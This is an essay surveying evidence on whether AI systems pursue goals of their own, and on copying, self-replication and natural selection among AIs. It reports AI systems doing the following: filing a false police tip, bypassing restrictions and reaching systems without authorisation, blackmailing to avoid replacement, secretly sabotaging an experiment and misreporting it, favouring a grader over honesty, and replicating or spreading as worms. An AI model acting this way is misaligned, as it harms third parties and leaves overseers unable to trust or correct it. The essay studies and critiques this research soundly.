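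In July 2026 Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled in and submitted the form, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police later found the tip marked as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

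The model lied to the police, but there is no sign that it was trying to influence the investigation. Its task was to do the sort of thing people do on a web page, and people use this page to send tips. It made one up because it needed something to write in the box.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this type of mistake and several others. Claude also used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment or an access token. In most of the cases, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence". The company judged that the cases did very little harm.

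Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier, more serious cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found that the models kept trying to solve the exercises throughout, did not hide what they had done, and in some cases tried to end the task.

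To test whether the false instructions explained the attacks, Anthropic edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the same model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left the internet available. The model took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and these affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

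These incidents, together with the shortcuts that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues observed, are strong evidence that capable models sometimes pursue an assigned goal by means that nobody approved. An agent can do a lot of damage this way. But people had supplied the goal in each case, and nothing in the incidents suggests that Claude would have kept pursuing it after someone withdrew it. The behavior is therefore far from that of a new species competing with humanity.

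### Siding with the grader

A goal that came from training would be harder to remove. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader often decides which answers earn a reward. The model might learn to do what its users want, or to do whatever earns a high score. The two kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what users want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed about its grader:

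1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, about a world in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leaders want the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents in which the two preferences were swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same task. If each copy does what it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader and not the company.

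The documents need to describe both the grader's preference and the user's. In early trials they described only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that did what the grader liked might then have been trying to please the user.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed at ability and left out safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish. The results were:

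| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model's beliefs about the grader made about five times as much difference late in training as earlier. In one run, the late version reasoned that the company's leaders would regard a broken promise as a serious failure, but it broke the promise anyway because it expected the grader to check only whether the program worked.

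The researchers also tested habits with no moral significance, such as whether the model uses single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence rose during training. The balance between users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law, which served as a control, changed much less. This difference makes it unlikely that the later versions were simply better at absorbing whatever the documents contained.

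The method, which resembles the thermostat test of Kenton and colleagues, also gave sensible results on models whose aims the researchers already knew. They trained three models to please a user, a grader or the company, and the method usually identified the right one, although the user-pleasing model sometimes appeared to favour the grader. A separate model, which Redwood Research's training had led to cheat on coding tests, shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

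There are still good reasons for caution. The increase comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short programming problems. These versions also lacked the safety training that OpenAI gave the released o3. The documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs about the grader, since both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often than before. The method cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim.

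Other evidence suggests that models besides o3 have this problem. Højmark and colleagues cite an internal monitor that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, although those episodes never mentioned grading. In a November 2025 study, Anthropic trained an experimental model in coding environments it had used to develop Claude. The model began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools without being trained to, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*.

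Reward-seeking is the best-supported example so far of a goal that nobody assigned. It could persist across tasks, because the model may treat the next task as graded too. But it need not lead to the survival instinct that Omohundro predicted. Alparslan and colleagues found less reasoning about survival and similar aims in a smaller model after reinforcement learning than before, so a system could plausibly become more reward-seeking without trying harder to stay switched on.

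### The blackmail tests

The best-known evidence that a model might have a goal of staying switched on comes from tests Anthropic reported in June 2025. Anthropic had models act as agents in a simulated company, with access to its internal emails. In one run, Claude Opus 4 found emails suggesting that the company would shut it down and others revealing that an executive was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair.

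The Jerusalem Post reported that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or other insider misconduct in up to 96% of tests. It was most likely to do so when it faced replacement or a conflict between goals. Models from other companies behaved similarly and often disobeyed explicit instructions.

The model would have a stable preference for survival if it blackmailed people because it wanted to keep operating, and would act on that wish elsewhere. But a model with a goal to achieve for the company could also treat its own survival as a means to that goal, like Omohundro's chess robot. We can't determine which explanation is right from a high rate of blackmail in one kind of story.

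Anthropic later concluded that the original source was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reported the company's claim that newer models no longer behave this way. If so, the tendency was real and engineers were able to find and remove it, but it was closer to a learned behavior than to a drive that every intelligent system must have.

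Some disobedience remained after blackmail was removed. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in other simulated workplaces. In one, an AI company was about to run an experiment that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Messages in the simulation showed that the AI agent had already objected and that the project's leader had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported that it had gone normally. It admitted this only when the leader asked directly.

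Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs combined, although most of them sometimes blocked or altered the experiment and told the team. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly in this way in 13 of its 20 runs, and the next version, Opus 4.7, in 2. These numbers can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers had searched for scenarios in which particular models would misbehave.

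### Preferences between 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure models' preferences without putting a model in a dramatic situation. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they preferred. They reversed the order of each pair so that a habit of choosing the first answer would not count as a preference.

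One sign of incoherent preferences is a cycle, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a painting, and a painting to a parrot. Three comparisons can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model that answered at random would produce cycles 25% of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. Larger models also tended to value a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results, in line with decision theory.

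The most disturbing results concern trade-offs between lives. The researchers fitted a curve of the form a ln N + b to the value a model seemed to place on N lives in a country. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first, one life there is worth ten in the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, although it might deny such preferences if asked directly.

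These answers are too orderly to be random. But nearly all of them came from the same type of question, and a stable preference should also appear in answers to other types. When Mazeika and colleagues let models answer freely, for example by naming one painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option they had rated highest a little over 60% of the time. The earlier ratings clearly helped predict the models' choices, but left many of them unexplained.

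Later experiments make stability look more doubtful. The late version of o3 kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed the grader rewarded, so it did not have a firm preference for honesty. GPT-5.5 behaved inconsistently in another of the simulated workplaces that Lynch and colleagues built. In this one, the founder of a failing company was hiding a payment to himself from investors. In one run the model helped him and deleted the payment record, but refused to falsify the board's minutes. In another it refused to send a misleading notice. In a third it sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud and warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop.

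In those runs, GPT-5.5 sometimes helped the founder and sometimes worked against him, while an adversary with lasting goals should pursue the same outcome as circumstances change. This inconsistency does not settle the question, because the conversations were not identical and people can also be inconsistent. Someone who values honesty may still lie under pressure. In early 2026, Anthropic researchers asked the more general question of whether AI would fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by being a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal.

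### Role-play and the chimpanzees

Christopher Summerfield and his colleagues at AISI think that many researchers have accepted weak evidence of AI scheming, meaning the secret and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which her trainers took as evidence that she could combine words to make new meanings. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee called Nim. But when he reviewed hours of video and counted Nim's signs, he found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted them. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs begging for an orange. He had learned that making many signs brought food, and the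 trainers had remembered the combinations that looked like language.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and exaggerated interpretations. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker online and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who repeat it often omit that a researcher suggested the hiring website and operated the browser. In a study of AI cheating at chess, the researchers' definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones.

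Their comparison also raises a problem with the blackmail test. The researchers wrote a story in which a model had a goal, somebody threatened it, and blackmail was the only promising response. Language models are very good at continuing stories. An actor can play a gangster convincingly, and even improvise new crimes for him, without wanting to hurt anybody. Summerfield and colleagues apply this to AI, which they describe as a role-play machine with no single character of its own. If they are right, the test shows what sort of character the researchers wrote, and it has a similar problem to the research on Nim, whose trainers saw what they hoped to see in his signs.

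They make a similar point about experiments in which a model receives one instruction to finish some work and another to let itself be shut down. A model that has to recommend one dessert but reads that another is better might waver between them, and nobody would take that as a sign of extinction risk. The shutdown experiment may have the same structure, but with a more frightening scenario.

This criticism also applies to the simulated AI company, because Gemini 3.1 Pro's earlier objections were written into the messages it read. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that the situation might be a test, which it did more often than any other model. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether suspecting a test affected its behavior.

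In another scenario, Claude kept raising the alarm about a safety problem after a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive told it to stop. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) asked what such deliberately constructed scenarios can prove and what incentives the companies have. The lead researcher replied that the findings still expose serious gaps in control and accountability.

### Behaviour without a script

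The actor analogy is limited because an AI agent can do real harm while playing a role. If an agent with a working email account blackmails somebody because it is playing a villain, the victim still has to deal with the blackmail. Some of Anthropic's researchers have proposed that Claude itself is something like a character in an AI-generated story. On that view, role-play would explain Claude's good behaviour as well as its bad behaviour, and developers would have to make sure it kept playing the right character.

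Several recent cases also did not involve a fictional story about a threatened AI. No one had written a scenario that required Claude Haiku 4.5 to mislead the police, for example. In another case, a volunteer who maintains the programming library matplotlib rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him. Lynch and colleagues describe this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. If so, the agent pursued its task unusually aggressively, but a single incident cannot establish that it held a grudge or would have behaved the same way in a different dispute.

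People using AI systems also sometimes see intentions that may not be there. In November 2026, some users accused Claude of silently sabotaging their machine-learning projects. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, suggests that unwanted initiative can look like sabotage. He also notes that Anthropic had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5.2's ability to help with some kinds of AI research. The company had earlier planned to limit the previous model, Fable 5, on such work without telling users, but dropped the plan after criticism. Poor performance that users noticed could therefore have been deliberate, but intended by Anthropic rather than by the model.

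Serious misbehaviour appears to be rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, and no strategic deception over long periods. For the cybersecurity assessment, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents as severe as the original four. But a rate just under 0.01% could still mean almost 100,000 attempts in a billion responses. A search by AI could also miss the most carefully hidden deception.

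Researchers have begun to meet some of Summerfield's standards. Højmark and colleagues stated a hypothesis, used a control and measured how often the behaviour occurred, so their result is much harder to dismiss as an anecdote. It supports the view that training can give a model an aim that conflicts with what its developers want. The evidence for stable preferences across contexts remains disputed. Mazeika and colleagues found impressive consistency in models' stated preferences, but nobody has shown that a model's preferences about the world keep directing its actions when its role, task and expectations of reward all change.

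### Whether anything is good or bad for an AI

This dispute also matters for AI welfare if having desires is enough to have interests. But if interests require consciousness, even perfectly stable preferences would not show that an AI system has interests. GPT-4o's answers could rank its own wellbeing above a stranger's even if it had no wellbeing.

A model's own statements are weak evidence of whether it has goals or feelings. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing about pain, hope and the fear of death, so they could describe feelings whether or not they had any. Developers also train them in how to talk about themselves, which could produce false denials as easily as false claims. Breunig argues that a model's apology for sabotage is not evidence that it sabotaged anything. The same problem applies when a model complains of suffering.

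People who study AI welfare usually make more modest claims than their critics suppose. In 2024 the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo argued with several colleagues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or otherwise morally significant in the near future, but they did not claim that any existing system was. They thought companies should start assessing their models and preparing policies, partly because people might mistreat beings that can suffer or sacrifice human interests to protect machines that feel nothing.

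Anthropic has partly followed this advice. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was the company's first to include an assessment of a model's welfare. A few months later, the company let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. This precaution has little downside, so it makes sense even if the chance that Claude has interests is small.

Such an assessment can record which tasks a model avoids and its statements about itself. To infer interests from this evidence, researchers would need to agree on what makes something good or bad for a system, and those who think interests require consciousness would also need a way to detect it in a machine. They have neither that agreement nor a detection method, so there is no accepted test of whether an AI has interests.

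## Copying, speed and self-replication

AI systems also differ from people in ways that do not depend on having goals or interests. A company can easily copy a trained model, and the copies can often work faster than people. Buterin warned about self-replicating AI, meaning a system that makes the copies itself. Since 2024 researchers have tested whether AI can do this, and a few developers have tried to build agents that pay their own bills.

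### Exact copies and shared learning

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, explains that people can copy an AI but not a person because the two store what they learn differently. A digital model stores it as a list of numbers, and any suitable machine that loads those numbers will do essentially the same calculations. A brain stores it in connections between particular neurons. No two brains have the same neurons, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head. Hinton calls the brain's kind of computation "mortal" because the knowledge dies with the hardware. In his 2022 paper *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, he suggested that engineers might one day build mortal computers, since they could use far less energy.

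A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in about two minutes. Training a surgeon takes more than ten years, and each new surgeon has to start from the beginning.

Copies of a model can also pool what they learn. During training, many groups of chips hold the same model, and each group calculates from its own batch of text how the parameters should change. The system averages these changes and applies the result to every copy, so every copy learns from text that only one of them processed. People share knowledge mostly by talking and writing, which Hinton points out is slow, since a sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits of information while an update to a large model carries billions of numbers.

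This describes training better than everyday use. Developers usually keep a model's parameters fixed after release, so an agent that learns a customer's habits stores them in its notes, and other copies don't have that information unless somebody shares the notes or retrains the model. Outsiders also cannot copy a model whose developer keeps the files private. Exact copies can also behave differently. The 64 copies of Claude that worked on Jarred Sumner's project did different jobs because they received different instructions.

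### How many copies the training hardware could run

Training takes so much hardware that a developer could afterwards use it to run an enormous number of copies. The estimate has five steps:

1. To process one token (a fragment of a word), a model performs about 2 operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition.
2. To train on one token takes about 6 operations per parameter. The computer runs the model forwards, then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much again.
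3. Suppose that a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. The hardware gets through 150 billion tokens a day.
4. Running the model costs a third as much per token, so the same hardware can produce 450 billion tokens a day.
5. If one worker's daily output takes a million tokens, this is enough for 450,000 workers.

The size of the model cancels out, because both quantities are proportional to it. Fifteen trillion tokens is realistic, because Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, give a figure of more than 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or ten times what a person could say in eight hours of nonstop talking, so it leaves room for a lot of reading and reasoning.

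The weakest assumption is that the hardware works equally efficiently in both cases. In training, it can process all the tokens of a long text at once, but a model that is writing has to produce them one after another, and the chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory. The number of tokens in a day's work is also a guess, since an agent that reads long files or tries a problem many times may need far more than a million. The result changes in proportion:

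| Efficiency when running, compared with training | Tokens per worker per day | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 million | 450,000 |
| One third | 1 million | 150,000 |
| Equal | 10 million | 45,000 |
| One third | 10 million | 15,000 |

Even the lowest figure is the size of a large company's workforce, and the model's owner could assemble it on the day training ended. But the workers would be identical, so thousands of copies of one programmer might find most of the faults in a program within an hour and all miss the same one. The calculation also counts tokens rather than useful work, so it doesn't show whether the model is good enough to replace anybody.

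Competition for hardware also limits the number of copies. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that if one leading AI chip could run a truly human-level software engineer, the chip should rent for more than $250,000 a year at current salaries. Clark writes in *Import AI 467* that this is 15 times the present price. Patel expects the price to fall again once robots can build much of the supply chain. Until then, running each copy could cost as much as a good salary, even though copying the files would cost almost nothing.

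### Working faster than people

In MirrorCode, a test from the evaluators Epoch AI and METR, a model must rebuild an existing program that it can run but whose source code it cannot see. Clark describes one task that Claude Opus 4.7 finished in 14 hours for $251. Epoch and METR think the same task would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 working hours, so the model was roughly 6 to 49 times as fast. In calendar time, the ratio was about four times larger, because the model did not stop for nights and weekends.

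MirrorCode suits AI well, since the model can compare its program with the original any number of times. For 17 of the 25 programs, at least one run achieved a perfect score. But speed can also help with physical work. In August 2025, people using an older Claude model took 181 minutes to get a four-legged robot through a set of tasks. By May 2026, Opus 4.7 was completing all but one of them alone in under ten minutes. The people had spent most of their time working out how to control the robot, and the robot itself did not get much faster.

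Speed distinguishes AI from people more than from other machines, since pocket calculators have been faster than any accountant at arithmetic for decades. It matters to Buterin's argument mainly because it lengthens the feedback distance of a system that acts without supervision.

### Replication on a single machine

To self-replicate, an AI system has to find its own files, get them onto hardware that can run them, and start a working copy. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai ran an early test of the whole process. They connected two freely available models, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to software that let the models type commands on a computer. They then told each system to replicate itself as a running program on the same device, and did not intervene. A trial counted as a success only if the copy worked and was separate from the original. Llama succeeded in 5 of 10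 trials and Qwen in 9 of 10.

Pan and colleagues concluded that AI had crossed a "red line" and warned that AIs might form a species and collude against people. Their experiment supports a much narrower conclusion, because the researchers had told the system to copy itself, all the necessary files were in its own folder, and the computer had room for a second copy. Installing software under those conditions is a routine job for an administrator. Still, it was notable that models well behind the best of the time could work out the steps, sometimes more than 30 of them.

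In some failed trials, Llama did not account for the copy's need for a language model of its own, and once it started a dummy program in the model's place. In another, the system identified a possible conflict between two programs and shut down its own model, which ended the run. A system with a strong drive to survive would presumably have been more careful. Pan and colleagues also reported that a system could avoid shutdown by replicating, but they had added code that detected the shutdown signal and instructed the system to copy itself first.

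OpenAI and Google had found no such ability in their own models, but they had mostly tested separate parts of the process, as the Fudan group explained in a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). Some of those parts, such as obtaining a computer, are harder than anything in the Fudan trials.

The UK AI Security Institute tests these parts with RepliBench, a set of tasks that cover obtaining a model's files, obtaining computing power, installing the model and keeping access to the machine. In one task, a model has to buy computing power from a cloud company. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on the 11 evaluations the institute tracked, and by summer 2025 two models were succeeding more than 60% of the time.

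The models were best at getting money and computing power and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. Success rates on single tasks also overstate a system's chance of completing the whole process. If it had a 60% chance at each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴), even if nobody noticed. The tasks were simplified, and AISI thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

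### Worms that run their own model

By 2026 researchers had stronger evidence from a new kind of computer worm. An older worm, WannaCry, locked up hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017 and disrupted British hospitals. Like every worm of its time, it relied on flaws its makers had chosen in advance, so people could stop it by fixing those flaws.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that used a language model to work out a different attack for each machine. The model was small enough to run on a single powerful graphics chip. When the worm took over a computer with such a chip, it installed another copy of the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker machines sent their queries to that model. The worm therefore needed no account with an AI company, so no such company could cut it off.

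The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, for seven days each time. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network, and in two runs it reached a seventh generation of copies. It also broke into machines by using published descriptions of flaws disclosed only after the model's training had ended.

The test network was easy to attack. Every target had at least one known weakness, any machine could reach any other, and the network had no intrusion detection. The researchers had also written special tools for installing the copies, because the model kept making mistakes without them. With the tools, it installed copies on 88% of the machines it had broken into. The worm was slow compared with earlier worms, taking about five days to reach half of a very small network. The experiment is good evidence that an AI system can replicate and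 find its own computing power when defences are poor, but weak evidence about how it would perform against a well-defended company.

Other tests in 2026 had similar results. The website Live in the Future reported that agents tested by the research group Palisade in May copied themselves in up to 81% of attempts, again after researchers had told them to replicate and left the targets vulnerable. In October, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic suggested in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) that small models might be months away from spreading across household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. They found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger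 models completed the whole sequence, although Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) noted that the researchers had removed some of the security steps.

Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to be hard to shut down, because it would have no central point, but also slow, with its numbers doubling over days. Its slowness gives defenders a chance to stop it as clean air can stop an epidemic, by keeping the average number of successors per copy below one. If each copy makes a new one every three days on average, and people remove copies after an average of two days, each leaves two-thirds of a successor and the population dies out. If removal takes a week, each leaves more than two. Automatic security updates and quicker detection both lower that average, so d/acc already has a response to self-replicating AI that does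 not require deciding whether it is a mind. Clark imagines people releasing defensive agents that act like white blood cells, though those would also be autonomous.

### The Automaton

Sigil Wen's Automaton, which Buterin criticised in February 2026, was supposed to replicate and to earn its computing power rather than steal it as a worm does. According to the project's public description, Conway Research's *Automaton*, any Automaton that could not pay would stop existing.

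The program was an ordinary agent, a model running in a loop with software tools, plus a cryptocurrency wallet. Its creator wrote a first instruction, called the genesis prompt, and the program then looked for ways to make money. When its balance fell, it switched to a cheaper model and dropped less important tasks. It stopped when the balance reached zero. It could edit most of its own code while running, but not its basic rules, the first of which forbade it to harm people even to survive.

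People supplied nearly everything else. The Automaton ran on Conway Cloud, a hosting service that Wen was buying servers for, and it rented models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Its creator could top up its balance with a single command and had the right to inspect every change it made to itself. Conway Research gave no figures for any Automaton's earnings.

A successful Automaton could rent another virtual machine, put money in a new wallet and write a prompt for its "child", but this copied only the loop, not the model. The Fudan researchers had deliberately excluded models that run on a company's servers, because the original and the copy would both stop if the company switched off the model. By their standard, what the Automaton did would not count as self-replication.

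The Automaton stops when its balance reaches zero because its designers wrote that rule into its code, and they could have changed it. The threat of running out of money therefore does not give it the kind of stake in its own survival that Barandiaran and colleagues find in a bacterium.

Later agents have struggled to cover their running costs through honest work. In September 2026, Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, described more than a dozen emails to the news site Futurism from agents on a platform called iLands, most of them asking for paid work. One agent, called Yun, had received no orders in 26 days. Tangermann saw no reason to buy articles from an agent when ChatGPT would write them for free. Some people did pay. Bronsdon (2026), in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, had become curious after a philosopher at Google DeepMind posted a similar email,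 but curiosity is unlikely to provide an agent with a lasting income.

An agent with no owner to pay could in principle charge less than one whose owner wants a return. It would still have to win customers' trust, get through slow weeks without savings and, if Patel is right about prices, outbid everyone else who wants the same chips. Guan and colleagues' worm avoided all these problems by stealing computing power. The worm is so far the best evidence that AI can sustain itself, so people who want to prevent such AI will probably get further by securing computers than by closing cryptocurrency wallets.

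### Whether copying makes AI different in kind

Exact copying is a large difference between AI and people, but the case for an AI exception depends on a difference between AI and earlier technology. Spreadsheets can also be copied exactly, and printers have produced near-identical books for centuries. Self-replication and paying for its own upkeep do not set AI apart either. Computer worms have replicated for decades, and nobody considers one like WannaCry a rival mind, while vending machines earn enough to cover their electricity.

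An AI with goals is harder to stop if it can copy itself. A company can stop a single agent that is working against it on one server by switching off the server. If the agent has copied itself to a thousand machines in different countries, switching off 999 may achieve little. Copies could also cooperate unusually well, because they might all want the same outcome and find one another easy to predict, whereas an army of 450,000 people contains deserters and informers. Whether copies cooperate depends on their goal, however. Two copies that both want more paperclips in the world can work together, but two Automatons that each want money in their own wallet are competitors.

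Copying also helps people, because developers can put exact copies of a model through a thousand difficult situations before deploying it, which no employer can do with a job applicant. Højmark and colleagues gave copies of the same model different beliefs about its grader and compared the results. But any flaw that developers miss will be present in every copy.

Guan and colleagues' worm is the hardest case. Unlike WannaCry, it changed its methods when one failed, so it pursued a goal in the sense that Kenton and colleagues require. If somebody released a similar worm without the researchers' containment, it would keep spreading regardless of what its makers later wanted, in conflict with the needs of the computers' owners. Its adaptive pursuit of a goal would make it a competitor of a sort, though a narrow one that people had set on its course, and replication would make it hard to stop.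 I think copying and replication can at most multiply the effects of an agent that is already working against people, not turn a tool into such an agent.

### Natural selection among AIs

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks that copying could also change what AIs are like. Natural selection does not require DNA, Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues. It requires only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

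- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another.
- **Retention:** later versions resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

AIs meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies build different agents for different jobs, base new models on old ones, and copy whatever succeeds. Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfish AIs, meaning AIs that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He compares an agent told "don't break the law" with a rival told "don't get caught breaking the law". The rival can do everything the first agent can and occasionally something more, so it will tend to get better results, and competing firms will adopt it.

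A small difference in growth rates is enough to put agents with the looser rule in the majority, even if no one wants that result. Suppose that 10% of agents have the looser rule and that their numbers grow by 20% a quarter, while the rest grow by 10%. Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which in its simplest form gives the change in the average of a trait as Cov(w, z) / w̄. Here z is 1 for a loose agent and 0 for a strict one, w is the factor by which each type multiplies in a quarter, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × (1.2 − 1.1) = 0.009 and the average is 1.11, so the loose agents' share rises by about 0.8 percentage points, to 10.8%. If nothing else changes, they are in the majority after 26 quarters, or six and a half years.

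The same equation shows how people could prevent it. If fines and lost customers cut the loose agents' growth to 5% a quarter, their share falls to 9.6% in the first quarter and keeps falling. Hendrycks accepts that strong enough coordination could stop natural selection, but says such coordination would be unprecedented. He also doubts that punishment works well on agents that are good at hiding what they do, because fines then favor the agents that hide best.

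Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. An AI that automates a task and puts someone out of work often counts as selfish, even if it did what its owner asked. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he wrote with colleagues, extends the word to AIs that help people develop more intelligent but less understandable AIs. By this standard selfish AI is nearly certain to spread, but much of it would be a tool under its owner's control. The argument supports Buterin's exception only if selection also favours AIs that deceive people or resist correction, which is a narrower claim and needs more evidence.

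One of Hendrycks's own examples, the evolution of web browsers, points the other way. Google Chrome met all three conditions and replaced Internet Explorer because it worked better for its users. Selection favours whatever the environment rewards, and customers mostly reward products that do as they are told, though Hendrycks says a product that only appears useful can fool them. He also predicted that some AIs would take on human traits to appeal to people's compassion, and Yun's profile picture fits that prediction. But Yun had no customers, so selection was not yet favouring that trait.

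The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich have objected that AI development resembles domestication more than evolution in the wild. Wolves became dogs because people kept choosing the friendlier animals, and companies can likewise choose obedient models. The comparison is reassuring only if companies can tell which models are obedient. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that this may be difficult, since training that rewarded o3 for successful work also made it more inclined to please its grader. People can also select for dangerous traits, as armies have done by breeding and training dogs to attack, and Hendrycks is particularly worried about military competition.

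Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that feral AIs, which reproduce without human supervision, could be very dangerous. The AI worm is the closest thing to a feral AI that researchers have built, because it spread without any customer choosing it. But it could not evolve much, since every generation ran an exact copy of the same model. Perfect copying lets AI multiply quickly, but it also removes the variation that selection needs, unless people or the AIs themselves keep changing the copies.

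## Self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is AI improving AI, with each improved system better at making the next improvement. Copying an AI, by contrast, only produces more systems as capable as the original. Self-improvement matters to d/acc because defence depends on other people keeping roughly level with whoever has the strongest AI, and Buterin fears that the strongest "may pull ahead very quickly".

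### From automatic tuning to replacing every researcher

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, classify self-improvement by what a system can change. Ordinary training changes only a model's parameters. Some models also write their own practice problems, and others grade their own answers. More ambitious systems change their own code or design. A fully recursive system, which Weston and Foerster consider still theoretical, would do all of this and produce a series of more capable successors.

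In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan asked what a company would mean if it announced that its AI had built its own successor. It could mean that a language model suggested hundreds of small changes to the training process, and software tested them and kept the ones that helped. He calls this "glorified hyperparameter search". Hyperparameters are settings, such as how quickly a model learns, that engineers have tuned automatically for years. At the other extreme, it could mean that the AI replaced the creativity of the whole research community, hundreds of thousands of people around the world whose ideas all contribute to improving AI.

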